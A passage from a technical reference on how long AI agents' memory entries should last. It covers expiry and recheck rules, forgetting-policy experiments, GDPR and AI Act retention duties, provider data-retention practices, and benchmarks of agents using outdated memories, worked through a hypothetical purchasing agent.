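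GitHub uses a stricter rule for its coding assistant, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*, the assistant deletes a stored fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, and the timer may reset when Copilot "successfully validates and uses an entry". Copilot validates a fact about a repository by comparing it with the current code. This check is a good reason to extend the entry's life because it gives new evidence that the entry is true. Copilot can always consult the code, whereas the purchasing agent can check a price only by writing to the supplier.

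### Limits on the size of the store

When memory has a size limit, an entry lasts until another replaces it. First-in-first-out (FIFO) eviction removes the oldest entry, and least-recently-used (LRU) eviction removes the one that has gone unread the longest. Other policies remove the entry with the lowest importance score.

This controls costs and keeps irrelevant text out of searches, but it makes an entry's lifespan depend on how busy the agent is. In a quiet month, the £110 chair price could stay in the store long after it stopped being useful. In a busy week, hundreds of supplier emails could push out the ban on Supplier C. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) offers a proof that LRU eviction is the best policy when usefulness falls exponentially with age. The proof applies straightforwardly only to entries of equal value, and the ban matters far more than the finance lead's preference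 for tables.

A company with one purchasing agent may not need to evict any entries. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* puts the storage for one embedding at about 3 KB, so embeddings for 100,000 entries would take about 300 MB. If a limit is necessary, the software should not evict any entry whose absence would do harm.

### Events and completed tasks

The working notes on order 4471 should last until the order closes, whether that takes a week or four months. If the ordering system notifies the memory software when the order closes, the notes can expire then, and nobody has to estimate how long the order will take.

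Expiry tied to an event can fail if no message about the event reaches the memory system. If a buyer cancels an order by phone and never records it, the notes on that order stay in memory. An entry that expires with an event therefore also needs a latest expiry date, set well beyond the time the task should take. Some events, such as a reorganisation, end many entries at once and need their own procedure.

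### Setting a recheck date from costs

A company still has to choose how many days an entry should last, even when it can't predict when the entry will stop being true. One way is to compare the harm from acting on a wrong entry with the effort of checking it. The calculation here was done for this reference and is not a published result.

Suppose that a certain kind of fact lasts $L$ days on average and is equally likely to change on any day. The probability that it is still true $t$ days after the last check is

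$$P(t) = e^{-t/L}$$

The curve has the same shape as MemoryBank's, but $L$ describes the world outside the agent, and reading an entry doesn't change it. Let a check cost $c$ and an error cost $E$. Checking is worthwhile once the expected cost of error is higher than the cost of the check:

$$(1 - e^{-t/L})\,E > c \quad\Rightarrow\quad t > -L\ln\left(1 - \frac{c}{E}\right)$$

If an error costs 20 times as much as a check, the agent should recheck a fact when the probability that it is still true falls to 0.95. This happens after about 5% of the fact's average life, $L$. A price that changes every 60 days on average needs a check after 3 days, and a role that changes hands every two years ($L = 730$ days) needs one after 37 days. The company can estimate $L$ from its own records. If Supplier A changed its chair price six times last year, $L$ for that price is about 60 days.

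A successful check resets the probability that the fact is still true to 1 and restarts the memory's expiry timer. Reading the memory doesn't show whether the fact has changed, so under this rule it doesn't extend the memory's life.

An error costs more in some tasks than in others, so the agent may need to check the same entry before a large order but not before a small one. If a wrong approver's name could cost 1,000 times as much as looking up the right one in the staff directory, the recheck interval falls below a day, and the company is better off storing only a pointer to the directory. If an error costs no more than a check, as with the table preference, the agent doesn't need to check.

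An action that relies on several entries needs more care. If an order depends on a price, a rule and a name, each with a 0.95 chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 0.86, assuming they change independently, so about one order in seven would rely on at least one stale fact.

The assumption of a constant rate is often false. Suppliers issue new price lists in January, and staff tend to move at the end of a financial year. Where the company knows the date of a likely change, it should recheck just after that date rather than follow the formula. Estimates of $L$ will also be rough, and halving $L$ halves the interval. Even so, a rough estimate for each kind of fact will usually work better than one interval for the whole store.

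### Lifespans for the eight entries

The table applies these methods to the purchasing agent. It assumes that Supplier B's portal fault would last 180 days on average and that wrongly emailing a form costs five times as much as trying the portal.

| Entry | Lifespan or check | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Working notes | Until the order closes, or 90 days at most | Delete |
| Quoted price | 3 days, so most orders need a new quote | Keep as a dated past quote |
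| Approval rule | Read the policy for every order | Nothing to expire, as the store holds only a pointer |
| Approver's name | Read the directory for every order; if it is down, use a saved name no more than 37 days old | Delete the saved name |
| Portal workaround | Try an attachment after 40 days | Delete if the portal accepts it |
| Table preference | No fixed period; until the finance lead changes it or leaves | Delete |
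| Packaging goal | Until 30 June 2026 | Stop using it and ask the owner whether to renew it |
| Supplier ban | Until legal lifts it, with a yearly review | Mark as revoked and keep the record |

The probability formula doesn't suit the last two entries because neither describes a fact that a check could confirm. The packaging goal stands until the head of operations drops it, and the ban stands until the legal department lifts it. Counting reads doesn't suit these entries either. Under MemoryBank's rule, the retention score of a ban that the agent never read would fall below 0.1 in less than three days, while a ban that the software loaded before every choice of supplier would stay in memory even after the legal department had lifted it.

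The absence of an entry also has different effects. If the price expires, the agent asks for a quote. If the ban expires, the agent buys from Supplier C. Let $p$ be the probability that an entry is out of date, $E$ the cost of using it when it is, and $M$ the cost of missing it when it is still valid. Withholding the entry pays only if $pE > (1-p)M$, or

$$p > \frac{M}{M + E}$$

If buying from a banned supplier costs 50 times as much as wrongly turning one down, $p$ has to exceed 98%. For bans that last two years on average, $p$ would take almost eight years to reach that figure through elapsed time alone, whereas asking the legal department would settle the matter in a day. The ban should stay in force if nobody replies to the yearly review. The goal should instead lapse unless its owner renews it, because otherwise the agent would keep trading quality for cheaper boxes that nobody had asked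 for.

### Default lifespans in products

Copilot's rule was simpler at launch. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that memories would expire after 28 days and be checked against the current code before each use. Under a fixed limit, Copilot would have had to relearn a sound fact about a stable project every month. The current rule keeps entries that pass a check when used, but an entry can be checked only if it reaches the model. In the original design, which GitHub (2026) described that month, each session began with the repository's most recent memories. An older fact could have been left out until it expired, even if it was still true.

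The 28-day rule would work badly for the purchasing agent's table preference. If the finance lead asked for comparisons once a quarter, the agent would forget the preference between requests.

In AgentCore, raw events (the record of a conversation) expire after 90 days by default, and developers can choose any period from 7 to 365 days. Long-term records don't expire automatically, so AWS's lifecycle guide supplies code for a nightly job that deletes records past a chosen age, also 90 days by default. A company that switches on long-term memory and does nothing more will keep those records indefinitely, as it would with OpenSearch.

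The probability formula shows how these periods would suit the chair price ($L = 60$) and the approver's name ($L = 730$).

| Period | Where it applies | Chance the price is still right at the end | Chance the name is still right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | Copilot, unused entries | 63% | 96% |
| 90 days | AgentCore raw events and AWS's example job for long-term records, by default | 22% | 88% |
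| 365 days | AgentCore raw events, longest setting | under 1% | 61% |

The price is more likely wrong than right after 42 days, but a 90-day limit keeps it for about seven more weeks. The same limit deletes a name that is probably still correct.

AWS's lifecycle guide also recommends settings for the score by type of agent, from 7 days for a real-time support bot to 45 for a general assistant and 180 for a legal or compliance adviser. It gives a one-line reason for each setting but no measurements. Because each setting applies to the whole agent, it can't treat the purchasing agent's memory of a price differently from its memory of a ban.

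AWS suggests testing a policy by asking the agent the same questions before and after a clean-up and having a second model score the answers. This would show whether memories expire so soon that the agent loses useful facts, but it may not show whether they last too long. For example, one sample test passes if the agent names the programming languages "previously discussed with the user", so an agent with an outdated list could pass.

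### Experiments on forgetting policies

Few studies have tested these policies. The broadest comparison here is FiFA, Alqithami's benchmark, which simulates groups of 15 agents that socialise, plan projects and deal with crises with limited memory. The experiment tested six policies at five memory limits, from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 300 runs. The policies were FIFO, LRU, random deletion, priority decay (which favours important entries), summarising old events, and a hybrid of several methods. The composite score weights coherent conversation and completed goals at 25% each, social recall at 20%, and privacy and cost efficiency at 15% each.

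| Policy | Composite | Coherence | Goal completion | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0.635 | 0.667 | 7.8% | 0.935 |
| FIFO | 0.602 | 0.529 | 6.1% | 0.941 |
| Priority decay | 0.601 | 0.604 | 7.1% | 0.825 |
| LRU | 0.590 | 0.501 | 5.8% | 0.887 |
| Hybrid | 0.589 | 0.590 | 6.9% | 0.730 |

In the paper's table of composite scores, deleting entries at random ranked first and the most elaborate policy ranked last. The abstract gives the opposite result, with the hybrid policy scoring highest at about 0.911. The abstract is probably wrong, because the published weights reproduce the composite scores in the table. The table doesn't include results for summarising.

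FiFA's results do not show that random deletion is a good policy. Agents completed fewer than 8% of their goals under every policy, so the test reveals little about which one supports useful work. Social recall was almost perfect throughout because the benchmark scored only the references that agents chose to make. Many of the social facts never changed, so FiFA is a poor test of staleness. Differences in privacy were not statistically significant. Lam and colleagues cite FiFA as showing that policies such as priority decay preserve coherence and privacy without sacrificing functionality, but the results do not support a claim that strong.

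*FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems using records from a customer service assistant at China Mobile, a telecoms company. There were two sets of records, 443,902 interactions from Guangdong and 433,686 from across 31 provinces, and each had 1,000 harmful examples added from a public dataset. One system kept everything. The other could store only 70% of the data and removed the entries with the lowest scores, which combined quality, business value, freshness and a penalty for sensitive or harmful content.

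On the Guangdong data, the average query took 8.56 seconds with forgetting and 11.12 without. The system also removed all the harmful examples. The reported 30% saving in storage is just the limit that the experiment imposed. The system kept 99.99% of the records labelled "general" (generic or low-quality) but only 70.4% of those labelled "important". On the national data, the figures were 99.8% and 71.2%. A score that favours quality and business value should have produced the reverse. The tables report storage, speed and retention, but not whether the assistant gave better answers.

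Gu and colleagues also varied how fast freshness decayed. They settled on a daily rate of 0.05 for lasting business knowledge and 0.2 for passing context. At these rates, freshness falls to 0.1 after 46 days and 11.5 days respectively. They chose the rates for a customer service assistant under a fixed storage limit, and the rates have no obvious connection to how long a supplier's price stays correct.

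Two other papers deal with staleness more directly. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) separates what an agent stores from what it uses. Its system, RD-Forget, keeps the full history in an archive. For each question, a language model picks out the relevant facts and assigns each to a slot, such as one person's employer. If two facts in the same slot conflict, the model marks the older one as superseded. The system leaves that fact out of answers about the present but can still use it to answer questions about the past.

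With GPT-5.6 Luna, Li and Li compared the full system with a version that left superseded facts active.

| Test | Full system | Superseded facts left active |
|---|---|---|
| 86 questions on a long conversation | 91.9% | 68.6% |
| 78 questions on updated knowledge | 93.6% | 60.3% |
| 100 questions on revised facts | 74.0% | 51.0% |

These are the strongest results in favour of forgetting here, with scores falling by 23 to 33 points when the system stops forgetting. On the first two tests, the same model selected the evidence, wrote the answers and judged them, so its judgements may be biased towards its own work. The third test used a fixed matching rule and shows a similar loss. The method also takes a lot of computation. The selected evidence fits within 2,048 tokens, but the model has to reread the stored history for each question to select it.

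RD-Forget works well when the model correctly identifies what has changed. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) tested what happens when it doesn't, using synthetic chains of statements, such as a person saying they live in Boston and later that they have moved to Austin. Each statement had a label marking it as current or out of date. The software either gave the model every statement or dropped those labelled out of date.

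With perfect labels, dropping old statements raised answer accuracy on 204 questions by 18.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 23 points for a Claude Sonnet model. Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with random wrong ones. At the highest error rate, dropping statements lowered answer accuracy by about 18 points for all three models. The policy stopped helping when label accuracy fell to between 67% and 76%, depending on the model. Real errors won't be random, so those figures can't serve as thresholds for a live system.

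In a test on 150 questions with Haiku, wrongly dropping current facts did more damage than wrongly keeping old ones. At a 20% error rate, wrongly dropping current facts left a gain of only 4.7 points, while wrongly keeping old ones left a gain of 18. The experiment dropped statements from the model's input only for the question being asked, but permanent deletion would repeat the loss on every later question that needed the fact.

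Keeping everything and adding labels was risky. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the score by 15.7 points with perfect labels but lowered it by 11.8 with bad ones, because the model followed the wrong labels. Vinayaka recommends measuring on matched data how often a system drops facts it needs, or leaving facts in without labels if that isn't possible. In a small trial of such a check, half the questions were used to choose whether to drop statements at each error rate, and the other half to test that choice. This scored 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always dropping them and 56.9% for never dropping them.

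This is a reason for the purchasing agent to act on clear evidence, such as a newer quote for the same chair from the same supplier, rather than on a model's guess that a price is out of date.

### Deleting, archiving or withholding

When an entry's lifespan ends, the software can delete it, archive it somewhere the agent doesn't ordinarily search, or withhold it, which leaves it in place but keeps it out of the model's input. Withholding is the easiest to reverse, so it protects best against a mistaken expiry. The old chair price is useless for placing an order, but the company will want it if a buyer asks how much Supplier A's prices have risen. The working notes have no other use, so the software can delete them. Privacy law may require deletion even if an entry is still useful to the agent.

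Software can withhold entries by filtering searches on their metadata. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces metadata for long-term memory* (2026) describes up to ten searchable fields per memory store, each of which can hold text, numbers or lists. A company could record the packaging goal's last day as the number 20260630 and exclude any entry whose number is lower than that day's date. AWS also lets a language model fill in these fields, which is risky for expiry dates because one misread date could hide a valid ban or keep an old goal in force.

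Merging memories can keep information past its original expiry date. In the nightly job that AWS describes, a language model combines low-scoring memories into one summary, which replaces the originals. The TTL runs from a system-generated creation date, so the summary presumably gets a new 90 days. A chair price from March could enter a summary in May and remain into August. The prompt instructs the model to remove outdated information, but the model can't detect that the price has changed. Giving the summary the earliest expiry date among the originals would prevent this extension. AWS warns that merging can lose detail and suggests archiving the originals in high-stakes fields.

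Users can also mistake withholding a memory for deleting it. In May 2026, GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026) announced a switch that stops Copilot from storing or reading facts about a repository but leaves existing facts in the store. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking the agent to forget a memory held in the cloud only downvotes it, and deleting it permanently has to be done in the settings on GitHub. A developer who pasted a customer's details into a session and then told the agent to forget them could reasonably but wrongly believe they had been deleted.

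## Legal limits on how long agent memory may or must be kept

Data protection law sets a maximum period for keeping agent memory, record-keeping law sets a minimum, and the same text can fall under both. A company that chose every memory's lifespan for accuracy could still break the law by keeping a person's name after the reason for holding it has gone, or by deleting a log that a statute or a court requires it to keep.

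### How long a company may keep personal data

The maximum applies to personal data, which is any information about an identifiable living person, including a name or email address used at work. The EU sets this maximum in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept a version with nearly the same wording, which would bind the purchasing agent's company if it is British.

Article 5 of the EU's GDPR, *Principles relating to processing of personal data* (2016), lets a company keep data that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes. Point (e) allows longer storage only for public-interest archiving, research and statistics. The article doesn't set a number of days, as the Irish Data Protection Commission confirms in *How long should personal data be held*, adding that organisations must also take account of periods in other statutes. Under Recital 39,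 part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, a company should set a time limit for erasure or periodic review. A memory entry that lasts "until somebody changes it" therefore needs at least a review date.

People can also ask for deletion sooner. Article 17, the European Union's *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, obliges a company to erase a person's data without undue delay if one of six grounds applies:

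- the company no longer needs the data for its purpose
- the person has withdrawn consent, and the company has no other legal basis
- the person has objected, and the company has no overriding reason to continue
- the company processed the data unlawfully
- another law requires erasure
- the company collected the data when offering an online service to a child

Article 12(3) gives the company one month to report what it has done, which it can extend by two months for complex requests.

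Article 17(3) of the GDPR lets a company refuse to erase personal data only as far as it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, a public task, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims. For example, a company may need to keep the approver's name on a signed order as evidence, but the copy of the name in the agent's memory adds no further evidence.

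### What regulators say about agents

Data protection authorities began to publish advice on AI agents in 2026, none of it binding. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, issued the 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, a summary on a law firm's blog, people's rights of access, correction and erasure can extend to an agent's memories and logs. Where one agent does several jobs, the company should keep the memories for each job separate, because data collected for one purpose can end up being used for another.

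The Spanish guidance also covers day-to-day memory management. *A closer look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance*, from the compliance software company NAVEX, describes a catalogue of short-term and long-term memory that staff can search, erase from and restrict. It also recommends that components shared between several kinds of processing, such as the language model, keep no logs of their own. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* points out that a company has to tell people if an agent changes how long the company holds their data. For example, a company that has told suppliers' staff it deletes their emails after a year can't let an agent keep the same details for three years.

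Britain's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on agentic AI in January 2026 but expressly stated that it was not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. France's regulator published advice that summer. TrustArc's *Best Practices* (2026) lists this advice as non-binding and links it to Article 5(1)(b)–(e) of the GDPR, which includes the limit on how long personal data may be stored.

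The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they were still under negotiation in July 2026, when the EU published separate changes to its AI law.

### How long a company must keep logs

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a minimum retention period for the logs of "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Under Article 19, the provider (the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must keep those logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep only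 the logs it controls.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products under EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. Article 111(2) also gives a grace period to systems already on the market.

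The Act's logging duties wouldn't cover the purchasing agent, because buying office chairs isn't one of the high-risk fields. They would apply if the company also used the agent to rank job applicants in the EU. Other laws set minimum retention periods for ordinary business records. British tax rules, for example, generally require a company to keep purchase records, such as the invoice for the chairs, for six years after the end of the financial year. These rules don't cover the agent's notes about the chairs.

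The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where EU law requires a company to keep the data. Each rule therefore makes an exception for the other. A company can avoid most of this circularity by leaving names out of logs that would be just as useful without them. The six-month minimum doesn't justify keeping a log full of names for ten years.

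### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may be evidence in a lawsuit. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues, once a party can reasonably expect litigation. This duty overrides the organisation's retention schedule, including any nightly job that deletes expired agent memory.

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence. In January 2025, the magistrate judge declined to order OpenAI to preserve all of them. But she asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI resisted, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

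By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would set those chats aside without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output log data that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Days later, the court refused to reconsider the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

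According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as developers using the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models. It didn't affect Edu or Enterprise customers, and the court clarified the exclusion of ChatGPT Enterprise on 27 May. Developers with a zero-data-retention agreement were also exempt, because OpenAI had stored nothing of theirs to preserve. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but it moved the preserved ones to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

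In October 2025, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended, by agreement, OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats. The duty ended as of 26 September, 136 days after it began. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to 89 web domains the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from.

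The agreement gives no date for deleting the remaining data. On 22 October, OpenAI said it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025. If a user in the United States deleted a chat in May, expecting it to disappear by June, OpenAI could still have had it in late October. The lawsuit continued into 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that Wang had ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

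Article 17 may explain the European exception, though the stipulation doesn't give a reason for it. The article's exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member-state law, so an American order doesn't qualify. OpenAI could have tried to rely on the exception for legal claims, but it would have had to show that it needed every deleted chat for that purpose.

Each entry in the purchasing agent's memory should have a hold field that only the legal department can set. If Supplier A sues over the price of the chairs, the legal department puts a hold on the quote, the order, and any notes and transcripts that still exist, and the nightly job skips them. The agent should still stop using the old quote on its normal expiry date, because a hold only requires the company to preserve evidence. A company that can isolate the disputed records also has a better argument for a narrow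 order. Four months before Wang ordered OpenAI to keep everything, she had asked it about isolating records.

### Keeping the record of actions apart from memory

Much of the conflict between erasure and record-keeping arises because one store serves as both the agent's memory and the company's evidence. The agent needs an approver's name only while it may still send that person a request, but an investigator may need to know years later who approved an order and what information the agent had.

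The company can keep an action record that the agent can't read. Whenever the agent sends an order or commits money, the software adds a line with the time, the order number, the approver, the spending limit in force, and the identifier and version of each memory entry the model received. Few people have access to the record, and it has its own retention period. When a memory entry expires, the software removes it from the agent's store but doesn't change the action record.

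Suppose M. Hallam leaves the company in October 2026 and asks it to erase all of Hallam's personal data. The company deletes the saved name from the agent's memory, along with any copies. It keeps the name on orders Hallam approved, because it may have to prove who authorised the spending if a supplier makes a claim. But it has no such reason to keep the name in the log of the agent's directory lookups, so it deletes those entries or removes the name from them.

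The GDPR still applies to a log that uses staff numbers instead of names, because anyone with the staff list can look up the names. Using numbers does reduce the harm if the log leaks.

If the record holds only identifiers, an investigator can see that the agent used an erased entry but not what it contained. Logging every prompt in full would solve this, but it would also keep a copy of the erased text, and Inside Privacy lists excessive logging among the risks in the Spanish guidance. A reasonable compromise is to copy an entry's text into the record only when the agent commits money or grants someone permission.

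### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

Deleting something from an agent's store doesn't remove it from the model provider's systems. Providers' help pages list retention periods for their own products. Deleting a chat often doesn't delete the memory made from it.

In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to permanently delete a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it, with exceptions. According to its *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are separate from chats, so a user has to delete both the memory and the chat, and "Don't mention this again" deletes neither.

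Anthropic also removes deleted chats from consumer accounts within 30 days, according to its article *How long do you store my data?* Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that memory entries remain after the chat they came from is deleted. Under the older version of the feature, which some Enterprise customers still had in August 2026, deleting a chat also removed its content from memory within 24 hours. After the switch, an administrator used to the older version could easily leave personal data in memory by deleting only the chat.

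Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google deletes saved activity after 18 months by default, and users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit instead. Deleting a chat stops Gemini from using it to personalise answers. But if a human reviewer has already seen the chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

Temporary chats are also kept for a while. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, they can read existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized", but they can't create new ones. Incognito chats in Claude neither read nor create memories, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*.

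| Provider and date of its pages | Temporary chat | Memory from a deleted chat | Examples of longer retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Up to 30 days | Saved memories remain until deleted; logs of them last up to 30 days more | Security or legal obligations |
| Anthropic, summer and autumn 2026 | 30 days, or longer under an organisation's policy | Remains until the user deletes it or resets memory | Chats flagged for policy violations, 2 years; their safety scores, 7 years; feedback, 5 years |
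| Google, May 2026 | 72 hours | No longer used to personalise answers | Chats seen by human reviewers, up to 3 years |

These rules mostly concern chat apps. A purchasing agent is more likely to call a model through an API. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for API data, with exceptions for legal duties, policy enforcement and services where the customer controls storage. OpenAI's standard limit for API logs is also 30 days. If the agent reads M. Hallam's saved name on day 37, the last day of its lifespan, the provider may hold the name until day 67. A zero-data-retention agreement would remove most of those extra 30 days.

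Administrators should also check which products a retention setting covers. Anthropic lets Enterprise customers set their own retention period for chats, but that period doesn't apply to Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic also doesn't log individual members' changes to their memories, so an employer couldn't use the logs to prove when someone deleted an entry.

### New lifespans for entries with personal data

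Five of the purchasing agent's eight entries contain or may contain personal data. The only personal data in the other three is their owners' job titles, as long as the approval rule is just a pointer to the policy.

| Entry | Personal data | Lifespan chosen for accuracy | Lifespan with legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working notes | Names of buyers or sales staff | Until the order closes, or 90 days at most | No change |
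| Quoted price | The salesperson's name and email address, in the source field | 3 days, then kept as a past quote | Remove the salesperson's details after 3 days; keep the price, supplier and date |
| Approver's name | The saved name | Up to 37 days | Up to 37 days, but delete it as soon as the directory shows somebody else |
| Table preference | The finance lead's working habits | No fixed period | Review every year; delete it when the finance lead changes it, leaves or makes a valid erasure request |
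| Supplier ban | The supplier's own name, if Supplier C is a sole trader | Until legal lifts it, then kept as revoked | Until legal lifts it; then move it to the action record and delete it after six years |

A legal hold suspends any deletion listed in the last column. The six-year period for the revoked ban matches the usual time limit for contract claims in England. After that, the company would struggle to justify keeping a trader's name.

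If Supplier C is a sole trader, the trader could ask the company to erase the ban while it is still in force. The company can refuse for as long as it needs the entry to avoid buying from the trader, but if the trader objects, the company must show that its reasons outweigh the trader's interests. The entry "Do not buy from Supplier C" doesn't include a reason, so the legal department should keep a dated one in its own files, where the agent can't read it.

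## How often agents act on out-of-date memories

A fact can change long before its memory entry expires. If M. Hallam moved to another department the day after the agent saved the name, the agent could keep using it for another 36 days whenever the staff directory was down. Several studies from 2026 measure how well agents cope with outdated entries. The researchers put those entries in the tests deliberately, so the results don't show how often a working agent comes across one.

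### Changes that nobody announces

People more often mention something that makes an agent's memory wrong than tell the agent that the memory is wrong. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit conflict, in which a later remark is incompatible with an earlier memory, given common knowledge, but doesn't explicitly correct it. Their benchmark has 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics, and each one places the earlier and later remarks in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens.

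In a same-attribute conflict, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the later remark changes one thing and so rules out another. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. An email about M. Hallam's leaving party would affect the purchasing agent's approver entry in the same way.

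The benchmark asks three questions about each scenario, which makes 1,200 in all. For the cyclist, they are roughly these:

- Direct question: does the user still cycle to work?
- False premise: since the user cycles every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan?
- Ordinary request: can you suggest a commuting plan for this week?

The model passes if its response points out that the memory is out of date, objects to the premise, or gives a plan that suits somebody with a broken leg. Each cell of the table gives the score for same-attribute conflicts first, then the score for propagated conflicts.

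| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

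Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested. It detected 92% of same-attribute changes when asked directly, but flagged only 30% of questions that assumed the old state. Requests at work often contain such assumptions. For example, an employee who writes "send this to Hallam as usual" assumes that Hallam still approves orders.

The false-premise test is somewhat harsh. The question comes after the injury, so a model that trusts the latest statement has some reason to believe that the user is cycling again. A few propagated conflicts also require a bold inference. In one, the user finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, though a person might reasonably wonder if the user was on holiday.

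A language model wrote the dialogues, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. Grading errors at that rate couldn't explain the gap between 92% and 30%.

### Why memory software didn't help much

Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. Only LightMem scored higher than the same model reading the conversation history directly. The other four, Mem0, Zep, LiCoMemory and A-mem, scored between 5.1% and 8.3%.

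LightMem updated only about one in fifty outdated memories. When new evidence arrived, it retrieved the three most similar entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It then identified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update.

The other chance came when somebody asked a question. For direct questions, LightMem's top 20 results included the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but the old evidence ranked first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence in 5.2%. Better search alone wouldn't have fixed this, because even when the model received the new evidence, it failed 56.1% of direct questions, 78.6% of ordinary requests and 99.0% of questions with a false premise.

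Later papers report higher scores, though mostly for new memory methods. CUPMEM, a prototype from Chao and colleagues that retires old entries as new evidence arrives, scored 68.0%. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) adds a step that repairs the draft answer, which raised the score from 68.6% to 73.6% under the benchmark's strict protocol. *TRACE* (2026) reports 90–91% with a Gemini model on two of three groups of propagated conflicts. These set-ups differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2%, and they don't show what a newer model would score without such methods.

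Newer models may do better, but they still notice conflicts between memories more reliably than they act on them. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conflicting memories that had no single right answer. All five were better at recognising a conflict than at expressing suitable doubt or asking the user to resolve it.

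### Old and new versions side by side

Many changes are simple. For example, the memory store holds an old price and a new one, and the agent needs the new one. Murshed (2026) tested this in *StaleBench* with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete belonged to. The dates come from Wikidata, so no model had to judge which version was current. Murshed used 424 of the facts to tune the methods and the other 468 to test them.

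Plain similarity search put an outdated version first for 53.0% of the test questions, about what a coin toss would give. For example, a question about Peter Sagan's current team is roughly as similar to "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" as to "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies".

One remedy is to take the two closest matches and put the more recent one first. This raised the share of correct first results from 46.4% to 92.5%. But the share was only 53.3% for the 45 facts with three or more versions, because the two closest matches may both be old. A chair price that changes six times a year would belong to that group.

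Sorting also leaves the old version among the results. Murshed measures this with contamination@5, the share of questions for which the first five results contain both a current and an outdated version of the fact:

$$\text{contamination@5} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[\,T_q \text{ contains a current and an outdated version}\,\right]$$

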